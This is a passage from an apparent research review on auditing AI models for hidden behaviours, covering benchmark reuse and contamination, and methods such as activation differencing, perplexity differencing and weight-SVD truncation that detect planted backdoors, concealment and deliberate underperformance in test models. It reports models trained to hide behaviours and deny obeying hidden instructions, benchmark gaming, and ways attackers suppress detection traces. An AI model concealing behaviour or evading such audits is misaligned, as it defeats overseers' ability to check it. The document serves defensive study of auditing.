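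Anyone who builds a fresh auditing suite could make the same mistake. Suppose a builder wants new test models that are as hard as the old ones, tries an investigator agent on each candidate four times, and keeps those with similar success rates. If most of the candidates are easier than the old models, many of those kept will be easy ones on which the agent was unlucky. The fresh suite will then be easier than intended, which could hide a reuse gap. In a simplified version of Engstrom and colleagues' model, n measurements per item achieve only

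n / (n + c)

of the intended matching, where c is larger when the candidates are more alike. With c = 4, four measurements achieve half of it and ten achieve 71%. The builder can detect the problem by running the agent again on the chosen models and ignoring the runs used to choose them.

### Lost digits and new reading questions

A better test of reuse would draw old and new items from a single pool. MNIST, a 1994 collection of handwritten digits, nearly allows this. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were later lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them by working out how the creators had processed the original scans. They adjusted their method until the images it produced nearly matched the published ones.

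The rebuilt MNIST test set included digits that nobody had tested a model on in 25 years of research. Error rates on these digits were slightly higher, rising from 0.82% to 1.08% for LeNet-5, an early neural network, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best model tested. The ranking of models barely changed. Some of the increase probably came from harder digits, since the error rate of a nearest-neighbour method with very little to tune also rose, from 2.95% to 3.19%. The original test set was also not a random sample of the pool of digits it was drawn from. Just 48 census employees, with comparatively neat handwriting, had written about half of it.

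Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to everyone testing on the same digits. Suppose classifier A gets 200 of the 10,000 digits wrong and classifier B gets 170 wrong. Only the digits on which they disagree show which is better. If A alone misclassifies 40 digits and B alone misclassifies 10, the split is so unlikely to be luck that we could still conclude B is better even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. The error rates themselves become unreliable much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin around A's 2% error rate is already 0.5 points, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two classifiers.

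In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a language benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Each SQuAD question is about a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a phrase in that passage. Miller and colleagues paid people to write questions about new Wikipedia passages, then used the same procedure for newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran more than 100 existing models on the new questions and answered a sample themselves. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

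| Source of new passages | Models' average fall | Slope of new against old scores | Humans' average fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points | 0.92 | 2.7 points |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 points | 1.02 | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 1.19 | 2.9 points |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 points | 1.36 | 3.0 points |

The new Wikipedia questions may have been harder to answer in the expected form, since the best model and the humans both lost 2.7 points. The slope of 0.92, which reflects larger losses by the best models than by some weak ones, may therefore not be a sign of mild overfitting.

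Scores fell far more when the text came from a source other than Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result resembles a reuse gap, while the results on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews resemble recipe gaps. The ranking of the top models also became less reliable. XLNet, the best model on the original test, lost nearly 10 points on newspaper articles, much more than models with similar scores, and came fifth on Amazon reviews. Training on more varied data helped some models. One trained on six datasets beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others trained on varied data were no more robust for it.

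SQuAD's organisers keep the test answers secret but publish a development set with answers, which researchers use heavily. Nearly every model still scored about the same on both sets, except for three whose builders had trained them on the development set.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

One explanation for this stability is that the competing models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 28% of the images and all were wrong on about 5%.

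Similarity between models slows overfitting because luck can make two models' scores differ only on images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Mania and colleagues found even greater similarity among models that an automated search had designed for CIFAR-10. Pairs of the search's 20 highest-scoring designs agreed on nearly 98% of images on average.

ImageNet's size probably protected it more than the similarity between models did. According to Mania and colleagues, even if the models were unrelated, someone could test about 257,000 of them on its 50,000 images and be 95% confident that every score was within 1 point of its true value. This assumes that nobody chose the models based on earlier results. Accounting for the measured similarity raises the number about fourfold. Under a stronger assumption about which images are easy for every model, it rises to about 100 million.

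### Language models that may have seen the test

The image classifiers in these studies were trained on a fixed set of images that didn't include the test images. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers circulate. The older rebuilds therefore can't show whether a language model's score is trustworthy.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from AI. The researchers took care to match the difficulty of the original. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people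 solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

Some models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude, lost very little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to lose more, which suggests these models had partly memorised the questions. The overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

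These results are less reassuring than the ImageNet ones, because the size of the drop depended on who built the model. A buyer who used GSM8K to compare a Phi model with a Claude model would have been misled, since only the Phi score was inflated. Zhang and colleagues also tested several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard and found that many did much worse on the new problems. They concluded that these models' high scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark.

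### Reworded questions and matched controls

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, each paraphrased in five ways by a language model. Scores fell noticeably, but the ranking stayed fairly stable. The paper concludes that models struggle with variations in wording. But an awkward paraphrase can be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes earlier research in which models with no known exposure to the HellaSwag benchmark scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of it.

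Opoku and Banahene tried to separate the effect of earlier exposure from the effect of rewording. They compared each public question with two reworded versions that kept its facts and answer, then repeated the comparison on private questions that no model could have seen. If a model also does better on the original wording of the private questions, the rewording must be responsible. They audited five openly available models on questions from GSM8K and from ARC, a set of school science questions, and found no advantage that pointed to earlier exposure.

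They then showed that such a result proves little. They deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions. Accuracy on that wording rose by 25 points relative to questions they hadn't trained on, but accuracy on unseen paraphrases also rose, by 19 points. An audit that compares the two can detect only the 6-point difference, so it would miss about 76% of the effect, though the uncertainty is large (50% to 113%). The audit's rule for declaring a problem also flagged a planted 10-point advantage at most 11% of the time.

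Planting an old behaviour in a new model would be a similarly weak test of an auditing tool, because a tool tuned to that behaviour could still find it.

AI agents can also find benchmark answers while taking the test. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark set-ups on a leaderboard for agents that do tasks such as writing code and browsing the web. They confirmed that benchmark material had leaked in four of the set-ups, into places such as the agents' prompts or the scoring software, though one leak was only in an older version. They also ran 40 web searches based on 20 coding tasks, and 7 led directly to the solution. These searches don't show that any agent had looked up solutions, but a score alone wouldn't show whether one had.

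To look for memorisation, researchers paired bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with similar reports from the same software projects that weren't in the benchmark. They asked two models which file needed changing. After they removed a duplicate and any pair in which either report gave the answer away, 100 of 199 pairs remained. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark reports and 61% of the others. With only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for this 10-point difference ran from −3 to 23, so it could have been chance. Clearer bug reports could also have caused it, because people had selected the benchmark's reports partly for clarity.

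### Does the record carry over to auditing suites?

The most important difference is the number of test items. For ImageNet models, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' results. If 100 equally good models had results with that correlation, luck would inflate the best score by about 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 images, but by about 15 points on a suite of 14 behaviours whose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.35. Several of the worst gaps in the Kaggle competitions also came from very small test sets.

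Comparing tools on the same behaviours helps much less than it does on MNIST. If one tool beats another on 11 of 14 behaviours, the result is statistically significant, since a result at least this good would have about a 3% chance if the tools were equally good. It is no longer significant if it is the better result from two such comparisons. Even a win on all 14 would remain significant only if corrected for 819 comparisons or fewer, compared with 4,545 for the two digit classifiers. Rebuilding the suite with 14 new behaviours wouldn't settle much either, because a tool's score could easily change by up to 26 points by chance.

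ImageNet and MNIST remained useful even though their test labels were public, because researchers generally kept the test images out of training. Auditing researchers could also keep their test models out of training, but they study those models more closely, down to the transcripts of failed runs. ImageNet researchers could study individual mistakes too, but with 50,000 images they had little to gain from fixing them one at a time. In an auditing test with 14 behaviours, fixing two mistakes can raise a score by 14 percentage points. Tools that learn from model organisms are at greater risk, because some of the test models or their behaviours could end up in the training data, as happened with the three SQuAD models.

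An auditing suite of model organisms could be rebuilt more closely than ImageNet, because it comes mostly from code and AI-written data. Its builders could rerun the pipeline almost exactly, as long as the AI models that wrote the data are still available. Recht and colleagues couldn't recreate the judgement of workers from a decade earlier, and the small differences lowered scores by several points. Rerunning the pipeline would therefore let builders measure the reuse gap more cleanly than was possible with ImageNet. It wouldn't measure the other two gaps, which the SQuAD results suggest could be much larger. Yadav and Bottou similarly concluded from MNIST that a change in the data is far more dangerous than overusing a test set that represents the data well.

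Few teams build auditing tools, so they have probably made far fewer attempts on any one suite than researchers have made on ImageNet. This should reduce overfitting, although one team with an automated search could try as many versions as a whole research field. Having few tools also makes overfitting harder to detect, because the slope of new scores against old ones becomes unreliable. Suppose the scores of 13 tools have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the sampling error specific to each tool has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Tools with high scores tend to have been lucky, so the expected slope on a fresh suite is only about 0.8 even if nobody has tuned anything. On ImageNet, this kind of luck was too small to affect the slope noticeably.

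That calculation assumes that the tools mostly succeed on the same behaviours, with a correlation of 0.8. This is plausible for successive versions of one tool, so the protection Mania and colleagues describe should apply to them. It is much less plausible for a sparse autoencoder and a text-completion tool, which rely on very different kinds of evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected slope without tuning falls to about 0.6.

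Differences between auditing tools also make the most reassuring part of the record, the stable rankings, less likely to carry over. ImageNet classifiers learned from the same photographs and mostly worked in similar ways, so harder images reduced their accuracy about equally. A change in how researchers plant a behaviour could make one auditing tool fail without affecting another, as the uneven results of scaffolded text completion on AuditBench suggest. The ranking of tools could therefore change on a new suite even if nobody had reused the old one.

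## Traces left by the way test models are made

Researchers usually plant a behaviour using repetitive data. Each of AuditBench's document-trained models, for example, learned from 40,000 texts about one fictional assistant with one odd habit. Such training tends to teach the model the behaviour and also make it more likely to bring up the subject of its training data, whatever it is reading or writing. A tool can detect this tendency without asking the model sensible questions or weighing its answers, so it can score well without any skill at auditing.

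If behaviours that arise in ordinary training don't leave such traces, the traces are artefacts of how the test models were made. In that case, a tool that relies on them has a weakness that will show up only in the recipe gap or the planting gap.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured these traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared 33 model organisms with the models those organisms came from, in three steps:

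1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, take the activations in the middle layer and subtract the original model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average these differences over all the passages, separately for each position.

If h is a model's activation at position j, the result is

δⱼ = average of ( h(fine-tuned)ⱼ − h(original)ⱼ )

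This average pointed toward the topic of the training data, even though the passages were about other things. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how the model handles that one topic.

The researchers read the difference in two ways. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt made of words that are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. They insert the difference at the last token of this prompt, and the model continues the pattern with whatever word the difference most resembles. A language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words for each organism relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the underlying model. The words for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes included "culinary".

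The second way is to steer the model with an enlarged copy of the difference while it answers an unrelated question. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on reckless financial advice answered the same request with a tip about high-growth stocks.

The cat model was trained only on number sequences, written to pass on a preference for cats. Its ten most likely decoded words still included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". So the trace can reveal a preference the model has acquired as well as the subject of its training text.

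To measure how much this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the decoded words and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. A second agent received only normal answers to the same 20 prompts. Both agents described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

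| Agent | Questions it could ask | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The first row is the most informative because that agent never questioned the model. It is close to a baseline that uses only the trace, and it still did far better than an agent with 50 questions. However, the high percentages are for meeting a fairly low standard. An auditor who learns that a model's training had something to do with AI regulation still has to discover that the model opposes it.

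Black-box agents did very well on one group of test models, which researchers had trained to play a guessing game about a secret word. The models' responses openly discussed the game, so a white-box tool could add little.

### Why the trace forms, and what weakens it

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict the examples slightly better by treating every text as if it were about cakes, and the training data contains no texts on other subjects for which this would make its predictions worse.

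They tested the idea on three small models. At each token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction of δ with the original model's, and changed nothing else. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the direction was useful there. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but fine-tuning had changed that model so much that swapping activations in any direction did some harm.

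Researchers tried to weaken the trace by keeping all 40,000 documents about a false fact in the training data and mixing in up to 80,000 unrelated web passages. Adding just 4,000 passages weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Mixing also weakened some of the beliefs the documents were meant to instil. With 4,000 passages mixed in, the trace in the smallest Llama model fell to the level of an untrained model, but the training also instilled the false facts less strongly. The beliefs weakened less in the other two models, but in one of them some relevant words never disappeared. Part of the improvement may therefore come from planting a weaker behaviour, which would be harder to detect with any tool.

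AuditBench's transcript-trained models had ordinary conversations mixed into their training data, while its document-trained models had no ordinary text in the first phase. Among models trained with SFT to conceal their behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but made almost no difference on the transcript-trained ones. That fits the overfitting explanation, but documents and conversations also differ in other ways, and unlike some other experiments, this comparison doesn't control for the strength of the behaviour.

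The trace was still detectable when the researchers compared the organisms with versions of the models from before any chat training. The agent did about as well as in the earlier comparison, even though the difference now included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant. But the narrow fine-tuning was the last training the model received. A behaviour learned halfway through a long and varied training run might be much harder to detect.

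### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity differencing finds similar traces in a model's output, without looking at its activations. Three independent researchers introduced the method in 2026, borrowing from earlier work on getting models to reproduce memorised training data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

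where p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 3 means that the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

The method works as follows:

1. Take about 10,000 fragments of ordinary text, each three tokens long.
2. Have the model organism continue each fragment for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the likeliest next token. The fragment can stand alone or form the start of the assistant's reply to "Tell me anything."
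3. Calculate each continuation's perplexity under the organism and under a reference model, such as the organism before fine-tuning.
4. Rank the continuations by the difference and read those at the top:

D(x) = PPL(x, reference) − PPL(x, organism)

Suppose an organism writes that a fictional assistant is known for flattering its users. The organism's perplexity for that sentence might be 3 and the reference model's 40, a difference of 37. A sentence about the weather might have perplexities of 5 and 6, a difference of 1, and rank far lower.

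The developers tried the method on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These included models with false beliefs, models with hidden goals, and models with backdoors, meaning behaviours that should appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. For the vast majority, continuations among the top 100 revealed the planted behaviour. With backdoored models, the method often recovered the secret behaviour without the trigger. If the backdoor made the model write a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first.

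A reference model from an unrelated family worked nearly as well, probably because the organism's perplexity is low on almost everything it writes when it always chooses the most likely token. The ranking then depends mainly on which continuations are improbable under other models, and many models can be used to measure that.

The method missed the underperformance in models that Britain's AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately, though in one case it found a decoy habit of using double negatives. It also found no clear signal in a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The evidence for the cat-loving model was ambiguous, though one top-ranked continuation described a language model with "the personality and interests of cats".

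The developers later gave the ranked continuations to AuditBench's investigator agent as a tool. The agent's average success rate was 73%, compared with 58.0% for the best of the suite's own tools. Its success rate on the document-trained models was close to the maximum. If that means about 95%, the rate on the transcript-trained half must have been about 51%, which would still be considerably better than plain prompting.

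Reuse of the suite explains little of this record, since the method had already worked on dozens of other models. A fresh suite from the same pipeline would probably produce a similar score. The method's developers were the first to warn against reading too much into the record. They argue that a strategically deceptive model would be unlikely to reveal its aims while completing random fragments of text, and that test models that do may give researchers too much confidence in the wrong tools. They recommend that anyone building a model with a hidden behaviour check that it resists their method. They also think the method is a useful low-effort first check on deliberately fine-tuned models, though finding nothing would not show that a model is safe.

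### One dominant direction in the weights

Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in the weights themselves. If W is one of the original model's weight matrices and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the change is ΔW = W′ − W. A singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks this change into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern of input, v, and produces one pattern of output, u. The singular value σ gives its strength, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. The stable rank summarises how many parts matter:

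(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Singular values of 10, 5 and 3, for instance, give a stable rank of 134/100 = 1.34, which means that the largest singular value accounts for most of the sum of squares.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* found stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2 in an AuditBench model, even though a rank-64 adapter could have spread its changes over many more directions. The post hypothesised that the strongest part of each matrix carries the planted behaviour and the weaker parts carry the concealment. If so, keeping only the strongest parts would produce a model that has the behaviour but lacks the training to hide it.

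To test this, the researchers cut all 56 adapters down to rank 1 and asked each model 15 questions inviting it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of the document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of the transcript-trained ones. In one example, the full model gave a bland answer about hedging too much, while the truncated one said it might be overly agreeable toward people with certain professional affiliations. That is close to its planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

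The uneven results make sense if truncation mainly undoes the concealment. The models trained on documents describing their behaviour confessed readily before concealment training. The transcript-trained models rarely did, so undoing the concealment couldn't make them confess much more often. Stable ranks were also somewhat higher in the transcript-trained models, which may make their behaviour training and concealment training harder to separate.

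According to the post, AuditBench is probably a favourable setting because each model has exactly one planted behaviour. The researchers also tried the method on the open copy of the 2025 auditing-game model, which had learned to exploit dozens of grading errors. Stable ranks were much higher in that model. Out of a possible ten errors, the agent identified none at rank 1 and three at ranks 2 and 3. The post also notes that low-rank adapters change weights differently from full fine-tuning, and that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to sort behaviours into separate parts.

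In AuditBench, the concealment may be easy to remove because the builders trained it as a second adapter while keeping the first one frozen. Concealment might be harder to remove from a model that learned to misbehave and to hide it in the same training run.

Two related papers suggest that the idea applies beyond this suite. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that the strongest directions in a weight difference correspond to fine-tuned behaviours, and that monitoring activations along them detects backdoor use almost perfectly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find a secret trigger without running the model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how the weights have changed, relative to a collection of harmless fine-tunes. Part of the trigger often scores highest, out of a vocabulary that has 49,152 tokens in most of the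 experiments. But the paper also shows that an attacker who knows about this score can suppress the trace during training without weakening the backdoor.

A trace in the weights may also show that someone has fine-tuned a model, but not whether the fine-tuning was harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested how well an existing method, based on the SVD of weight changes, could distinguish harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. Given one of each, the method would have ranked the harmful one as more suspicious 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method did considerably better.

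Getting results like those of truncation also doesn't require access to the weights. The conference version of the truncation work, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adds a black-box method that compares the probabilities two models give to each next token and amplifies the differences. It matched truncation on AuditBench, and it didn't need the original model, because the same model with a safety-minded prompt could serve as the reference. This suggests that traces of the concealed behaviour were already present in the model's ordinary token probabilities.

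### A fault in AuditBench's concealment data

The traces described so far are side effects of a method working as intended, but mistakes can leave traces too. After building the first version of the suite, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator agent's transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. One recurring problem was that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message, often as a reaction to that answer.

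The test models spoke as the user in 20.3% of the transcripts, and all but 5 of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models with KTO concealment. The KTO training data caused this. On average, 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the desirable answer, so training rewarded the models for speaking as the user.

After correcting the data and retraining, the builders sampled 200 responses to each of 20 prompts from the worst-affected model. Before the correction, 66.3% of responses contained an invented user message. Afterwards, the automatic check flagged 0.6%, all of them false alarms.

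A fault like this could easily have favoured one tool over another. The user-sampling tool gets a model to write users' messages, and the faulty models sometimes did this unprompted. An agent without the tool could therefore have received some of the same evidence, which would have made the tool look less useful than it was.

The overall scores give no sign of a large distortion. Sheshadri and colleagues announced the suite in March 2026 with approximate figures from before the correction:

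| Agent's additional tool | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | about 37% | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | above 50% | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | above 50% | 53.2% |

If luck within a behaviour varies as much as assumed earlier, two sets of 896 runs on identical models would typically differ by about 1.7 points, so the small fall in the first row could be chance. But the fault affected only the KTO half of the suite, so a fall of 1.5 points overall could also come from a fall of 3 points on those models alone. The March figures are too rough to show whether any particular tool gained or lost. The scaffolded black-box tools came first in both versions.

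Perhaps more worryingly, the suite's tests would not detect a model that talks to itself. They check that a model shows the planted behaviour and does not confess to it, and all 56 models had passed. Anyone who built a new suite with the same data would have reproduced the fault.

### Recited documents and lost abilities

In an informal note, a team of alignment researchers described existing test models as "fried" after checking several for general signs of damage. Most still did well on a standard test of general knowledge. But they followed instructions less reliably than the models they were made from and were worse at predicting ordinary web text, and nearly all expressed less coherent preferences when choosing between alternatives.

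Some of AuditBench's smaller models also reproduced their training data. The team collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen versions, without the usual prompt identifying the model as PRISM-4. About 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional company behind it. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the question, and about half of those presented the planted behaviour as fact.

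Together, these figures imply that about 3% of all completions revealed, for no reason, the behaviour the auditor was meant to find. If the rate were the same for every model, an auditor who collected 100 completions on any subject would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one such statement, so finding the behaviour would depend more on collecting enough completions than on judgement.

Side effects can also hide a planted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that sends the same messages to two models and reports how their behaviour differs. The team ran it on the organism that assumes its user is a woman, which perplexity differencing had failed on. The agent did not report the planted behaviour, but it reported several other differences that held up when the researchers checked them. The organism gave shorter answers, had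 largely stopped using formatting, and no longer pointed out that it was an AI when someone asked for medical advice.

That would count as a failure under AuditBench's scoring rule. Google DeepMind blames the test model, and suspects many others are "lobotomized" in similar ways. The agent was doing its job of finding what had changed, and most of the changes were damage. So traces of construction can lower a good tool's score as well as raise a bad tool's, and the resulting gap could be positive or negative.

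One of AuditBench's builders objected to the harsher descriptions of these models, pointing out that the builders had trained the Qwen versions in a format without the written reasoning that Qwen normally produces. That probably explains why one model reportedly used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time. The builder added that the suite's core results rest on the Llama versions, which seem to be in better condition. Three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on four tests of instruction-following. However, when Sheshadri and colleagues compared them with the original, they found occasional invented facts, such as a parameter count for PRISM-4, and some digressions.

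Another critic thought the evidence of general damage was weak and that the model organisms were roughly as good at being assistants as before. In this critic's view, the planted behaviours are too conspicuous, which is a problem for testing auditing tools, if not for other uses of model organisms. The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "fried" suggests on the question of whether a tool is tuned, because a model can be competent and still have planted behaviours that are too easy to find.

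### Behaviours that vanish under further training

Some auditing methods train the target model a little more, for instance on examples of honest admissions, in the hope that it will then reveal any hidden behaviour. But the extra training may erase the planted behaviour.

One group tested this on Llama 3.3 70B models trained to obey instructions hidden in an encoded part of the user's message and to deny doing so. The models initially obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted it in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers then trained them to acknowledge factual mistakes, a technique others had proposed for eliciting honesty. Afterwards, the confession rate was 59%, but the models obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most were confessing to something they no longer did. They also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

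Training on as few as 500 ordinary instruction-following examples reduced obedience to about the same level, so honesty did not cause the collapse. Changing the adapter's rank didn't help in smaller models, and neither did merging the adapter into the weights before the second round of training.

The same thing happened to a document-trained model with one of AuditBench's behaviours, flattery. It flattered the user in 22 of 25 conversations before the extra training and in none afterwards. After the training, it also made four false confessions. A tool that counts any admission by the model as a success could therefore score better the more completely it removes the behaviour it is meant to detect. Measuring the behaviour again after the audit would expose the problem.

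Mixing in unrelated data doesn't seem to prevent this fragility. The models with hidden instructions had learned them from about 48,000 relevant examples and some 430,000 ordinary ones. That is a much higher proportion of ordinary data than in the mixture that removed most of the activation trace, so a behaviour that leaves little trace can evidently still be fragile.

Other researchers found the result unsurprising because the planted behaviours were new and served no purpose in the second round of training, which are classic conditions for forgetting. A change to an existing belief may last longer. A model taught the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in 2024 still produced the claim 29% of the time after ordinary training, down from 77%.

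Trained behaviour can also be fragile in models meant for real users, not only in model organisms. A researcher who had worked with Chinese language models reported that most of their censorship training was similarly fragile, and that training on generic instructions removed the censorship about as well as training for honesty did.

### Whether real models leave similar traces

Calling all these traces artefacts is justified only if real models lack them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once. In models adapted to a single professional field, they found traces that were weaker than those in test models but still partly readable.

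Perplexity differencing found traces of training in a released model that nobody had built as a test for auditors. The method's developers compared a small Qwen chat model with the version from before chat training. Many of the top-ranked continuations concerned Chinese law, regulation and political values, even though the prompts were fragments of unrelated text. The developers saw no such pattern in the other Qwen models they tried, so a real model's training only sometimes shows in its output.

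Google DeepMind also ran its agent on pairs of Gemini models in general use and found many habits that presumably no one intended. One model kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. An older one added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to make weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm. Models in general use therefore do have real oddities for a comparison tool to find, but there are a great many of them and most are harmless. An AuditBench model is much easier to audit, because its most conspicuous trait is often the one the auditor is supposed to find.

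## How tool scores change when the same behaviour is planted differently

A tool that relies on traces of one kind of training should do worse when researchers plant the same behaviour in another way. Researchers can test this by changing the recipe used to plant the behaviour, keeping the behaviour and the tool the same, and comparing the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and each found that the recipe made a large difference. But no recipe was hardest for every tool, or even for one tool on every behaviour.

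### Making the behaviour equally strong

If one recipe plants a behaviour more strongly than another, almost any tool will find it more easily, whatever traces the training left. Suppose an auditor asks each of two models five relevant questions, and one model shows the behaviour in 10% of relevant answers while the other shows it in 30%. The auditor has a 41% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in the weaker model and an 83% chance in the stronger one. Comparing tool scores across the two recipes would then mostly measure how strongly each one planted the behaviour.

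Szablewski and colleagues dealt with this by measuring each model's expression rate, the share of its responses to relevant prompts that show the behaviour. They adjusted the training until the rates in their main comparison were within 6 percentage points of a reference recipe's, with one slight exception. They also gave each model 1,000 unrelated prompts, because a model that brings up the subject it was trained to favour at random is easy to catch. No model in the main comparison brought it up in more than 1% of its answers. An AI investigator then read samples of ordinary output, without any special tool, to check that the behaviour wasn't obvious. Two models failed that check, and the researchers left them and their close relatives out of the main results.

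Models that express a planted behaviour equally often can still differ in other ways. For example, the researchers planted a preference for Italian food that shows up in about 12% of relevant answers. One recipe needed 224 training documents to reach that rate, while another used 378,301 examples, of which about 1.2% carried the preference. This difference in the amount of training could itself affect what a tool can read. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in behaviour remain and that better controls might isolate the effect of the recipe more cleanly.

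They also point out that AuditBench doesn't equalise how strongly its recipes plant a behaviour. Its builders checked only that every model shows its behaviour more than the original Llama model does. Differences between recipes may therefore come partly from how strongly each one planted the behaviour.

### Three behaviours, seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues chose three harmless behaviours. One model gives false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Another favours Italian dishes when discussing food, and a third brings up submarines when discussing military matters.

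Each behaviour was planted in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published its entire training pipeline and data. Six of the recipes add a round of training to the finished model. They use example conversations, synthetic documents or DPO, each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. The researchers started from OLMo as it was before its own DPO stage, changed or added less than 2.5% of the preference data so that those examples favoured the behaviour, and ran the stage again. The model therefore learns the behaviour during its ordinary assistant training, with no separate round of training to leave a trace.

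They repeated all this with Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, which brought the total to 42 models. They made another 19 by repeating some of the training with the data in a different order or from a different source, making 61 in all.

The 96 distilled models come from a further step, in which a model that already has the behaviour (the teacher) answers a set of prompts and a clean model (the student) trains on those answers. Each combination of behaviour and base model had eight teachers: the seven trained models and one that was only instructed to behave that way. Every teacher had two students, one trained with unrelated data mixed in. Teacher and student always came from different base models, because a student built on the same base can pick up its teacher's traits even from unrelated text.

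The researchers then tried four white-box methods, mostly on the difference between a model's activations and those of the model it came from:

- An activation oracle described the differences on unrelated prompts, and an AI investigator used the descriptions to guess the behaviour.
- Steering added the average difference to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. An investigator compared the results with normal answers, and a judge graded its guess from 1 to 5.
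- The logit lens turned the difference into words, and the score was the total probability on words related to the behaviour.
- The Jacobian lens works like the logit lens but corrects for the way later layers transform the activations.

The investigators who used oracles and steering didn't know the behaviour, but the judge who picked out relevant words for the two lenses did. The lens scores therefore measure how much information was available, not whether an auditor would have recognised it. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but dropped them because only one of twelve models scored above the level expected from noise.

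### How far the scores moved

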